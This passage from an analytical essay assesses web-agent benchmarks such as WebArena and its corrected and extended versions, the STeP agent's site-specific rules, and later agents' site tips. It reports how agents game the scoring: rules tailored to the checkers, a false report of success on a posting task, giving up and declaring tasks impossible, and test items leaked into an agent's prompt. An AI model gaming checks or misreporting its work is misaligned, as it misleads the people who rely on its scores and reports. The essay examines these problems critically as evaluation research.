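| Redesigned versions of the same sites | Fails if the address format changes | Fails if the shop adds the feature |
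| Unfamiliar live sites | Rarely applies | Rarely applies, and is wrong for shops that allow the change |

### Corrected scoring

By 2025, agents were good enough for WebArena's own errors to matter. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at the 684 tasks that don't use the map site. On 229 of them, BrowserGym, a general-purpose web agent, failed with each of three models. The team reviewed those 229 and found faults in 134, of which 75 were in the task or its reference answer and 59 were in the checking. Some checkers required an exact match although the task never told the agent to reply with the answer alone. Since 134 is about 20% of 684, even a perfect agent would score only around 80% on these tasks.

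*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami et al., 2025) audited all 812 tasks and kept the original sites. It clarified ambiguous instructions, replaced loose text matching with comparisons suited to each type of data, and checked the site's stored data after tasks that should change it. For the agent tested, this cut false negatives (correct work marked as failure) by about 11%.

STeP's profile rule would still work on WebArena-Verified, the new version of WebArena maintained by the software company ServiceNow. The "N/A" rule would need an edit, because the *WebArena-Verified* documentation requires a structured reply with a specific error code for tasks that can't be done. A developer could replace "N/A" with the right code in a minute, and the rule would be just as tailored to the benchmark.

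The new scoring would probably have caught STeP's false success on the Pittsburgh driving task. STeP gave up after Reddit rejected its post, and the new evaluator would require both a report of success and a post in the site's data.

Better scoring also reduces the advantage of knowing how the checkers work. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs judged by people. On its WebArena sample, people passed 55.1% of the runs by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the rule-based checkers passed 30.8%. For an agent using the weaker Llama 3.3, the figures were 22.4% and 18.4%. A developer who has studied the checkers can avoid having some successful runs marked as failures, as STeP's developers did with their rule about leaving a draft email unsent. Corrected scoring gives other agents credit for the same work,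 but it doesn't reduce the advantage of knowing the sites.

Scoring problems also affect WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset that many researchers use because it is cheaper to run. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports that the recorded scores consistently differed from what human reviewers saw the agents achieve.

### New tasks on the same sites

Miyai and colleagues' WebChoreArena benchmark has 532 new tasks on WebArena's shop, shop administration, Reddit and GitLab sites. Most are long chores, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. The team left out the map site, partly because its location search had stopped working in April 2025.

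Even WebArena's frozen copies don't stay the same forever. *Web$hell*, an October 2026 paper on a different way for agents to use the web, leaves out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data wouldn't download.

In the WebChoreArena team's preliminary runs, GPT-4o reached 42.8% on WebArena. On the new WebChoreArena tasks, it scored 6.8% with AgentOccam and 3.4% with BrowserGym. The two agents later scored 45.1% and 48.3% with GPT-5. GPT-4o's drop can't measure overfitting, because the new tasks are also harder for people. Eight students averaged 50.2% on a sample with one task per template, compared with 78% for the students who tried WebArena.

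Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *WebDART*, ran STeP itself on WebChoreArena. Their results cover the four sites separately and leave out tasks that span several sites:

| Agent | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| STeP | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| BrowserGym | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| AgentOccam | 8.0% | 21.6% |

The percentages for each site imply that, with GPT-4o, STeP completed about nine of 467 tasks and BrowserGym about 14, a difference that could be chance. The GPT-5 results are more striking because the better model helped the other agents a lot and STeP hardly at all. Something in STeP's design seems to have limited the model's performance, but the scores don't show whether the cause was the site-specific instructions, the stack or a technical problem.

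Lack of site knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One WebChoreArena task asks for the three most-reviewed home audio products priced between $1,000 and $9,999. STeP's policy for listing products includes the URL suffix that filters by price, which should help with this task. The model would still have to compare review counts across many products. STeP completed only about three of the 117 shop tasks with either model.

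The GPT-5 column is also suspect because BrowserGym and AgentOccam scored less than half of what Miyai and colleagues measured with the same model. Yang, Hou and colleagues' setup may have lowered every agent's score, including STeP's.

### Temporary faults

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested how agents cope when a website malfunctions. It placed a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy can delay a page or replace it with an error message without changing the site. A person would normally reload the page and carry on.

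They ran STeP with GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks, again without the map site. They also tried adding an instruction to reload the page after an error:

| Condition | Success rate | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 12.4% | 12.6 |
| Network errors | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| Network errors, with reload instruction | 7.1% | 6.4 |
| Server errors | 5.3% | 3.0 |
| Server errors, with reload instruction | 9.0% | 7.8 |

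The drop in steps suggests that STeP often gave up soon after an error. Kara and colleagues found that agents reported tasks as impossible as soon as they met a network error. Reporting a task as impossible is the correct response to a few WebArena tasks, so some of STeP's roughly 24 successes under network errors may have come from giving up.

STeP's score without faults is surprisingly low, given that it scored 33.3% when the AgentOccam team reran it with GPT-4 Turbo. The proxy doesn't explain the difference, since STeP scored about the same without it. The change of model or the limit of 20 steps per task might explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

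STeP handles errors badly, but temporary faults are a weak test of how much it depends on particular sites. The same profile address works again once the fault passes, so general advice to reload is enough, but a redesign could make that address fail every time.

Researchers could use the same tool to simulate a redesign, because the proxy can rewrite pages. It could reject every address containing "/user/" and change the links on each page to a new format. An agent that clicks links would be unaffected, while STeP would have to recover after following its own instruction to a rejected address. Kara and colleagues list changing layouts among what existing benchmarks miss, but their experiments covered connection errors, slow scripts and deceptive pop-ups.

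### Unfamiliar and live sites

Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, could test the Princeton group's prediction about STeP. Xue and colleagues, who built the benchmark, tested six agents on it, but not STeP. Each agent started on the right site and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Some developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which also uses live sites.

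Most of that gap can be explained without overfitting. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and its tasks are easier. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that searched Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from their own benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to pass agents that wrongly reported success.

Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks are public, so STeP's developers could write new policies for them, but this would be a poor use of their time. STeP has 14 policies for five sites. At the same rate, the benchmark's 136 sites would need about 380 policies, and each site has only about two tasks on average, compared with more than 100 for each of WebArena's five main sites. A wide range of sites therefore discourages tailoring even without a hidden test set.

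Xue and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence on drift. They rechecked 650 tasks from the original 2023 Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. Real sites change enough to matter for an agent like STeP. But the share of STeP-style policies that would break over the same period is probably lower, because a single changed step can make a recorded solution outdated, while an agent can often find another way.

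Another option is to host more sites. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications, with different layouts and ways of working. Rules written for WebArena's shop or Reddit copy would help little on most of them. With 15 tasks per application, new rules for one application would help with more tasks than rules for one site on Online-Mind2Web, but fewer than on WebArena. In results from November 2026, *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports a top score of 62.3%, shared by two general-purpose coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5.

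### Site knowledge in later agents

Developers kept adding site knowledge to their agents after STeP. In January 2026, *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) reported a WebArena score of 71.2%, more than double STeP's and almost 10 points above the best earlier agent in its comparison. The agent uses GPT-5 and 52 tips about WebArena's sites.

The team wrote the tips by running the agent on WebArena's tasks and studying its failures, which took less than one person-day. They then stopped editing the list and ran the agent on all 812 tasks. Their guidelines allow facts about how a site works but not solutions to a single request. Many of the published tips are facts of this kind, such as where to find GitLab's button for inviting members. One sends the agent to an alphabetical list of forums, as STeP's instructions do. The tip to put links in the body of a Reddit post and leave the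 URL field empty looks more like a fix for particular failures.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tested the agent without the tips, a comparison that is missing for STeP. On WebArena-Lite, removing the component that supplies the tips lowered the score from 72.6% to 65.4%, a drop of about 12 tasks. On WebChoreArena, the agent scored 47.4% with the tips and 34.4% without them. Nobody had used WebChoreArena's tasks to write the tips, so the tips must contain knowledge that helps beyond the original tasks. The result also confirms that site knowledge can raise an agent's score on new tasks when the sites are familiar, so a test of this kind can fail to expose an agent's reliance on that knowledge.

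The tips weren't necessary for a high score, though. In Miyai and colleagues' own WebChoreArena runs, ColorBrowserAgent scored 47.9%, while BrowserGym with GPT-5 scored 48.3%.

Other developers have used similar methods. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes starting prompts for different categories of WebArena task, loosely based on OpenAI's practice of writing a prompt for each site. Some agents, like the one that saved its own workflows, learn from practice instead. Yang, Hou and colleagues warn that practice on artificial tasks raises scores when those tasks resemble the test but often lowers them otherwise.

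As with STeP, whether this is legitimate depends on how the agent will be used. A score that includes site notes is useful to a company that will write similar notes for its own sites, but someone who wants an agent for arbitrary sites needs the score without them. ColorBrowserAgent's score without notes on WebChoreArena is 34.4%, and it comes from only four sites. Its 71.2% on WebArena is a less reliable guide for both uses, because the team scored the agent on the same tasks whose failures had inspired the notes.

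Wang, Zhou and colleagues also use their agent in a commercial travel planner to look up information such as flight prices on other companies' sites. The agent builds web addresses directly when possible, because the team considers clicking through pages more fragile. In the Princeton paper's example, by contrast, a hardcoded address is the fragile option. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report success rates above 95% in areas where they have built up site knowledge, but they don't report how often addresses stopped working.

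Copying test items into an agent's prompt is much harder to defend. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a later project led by the Princeton group, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that an agent from the official code of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, had examples from the test in its prompt. They had spent about $1,000 on runs before an automated review of the logs revealed the problem, and they discarded the results. They found the leak by checking what the model had received, without needing a new benchmark or a redesigned website.
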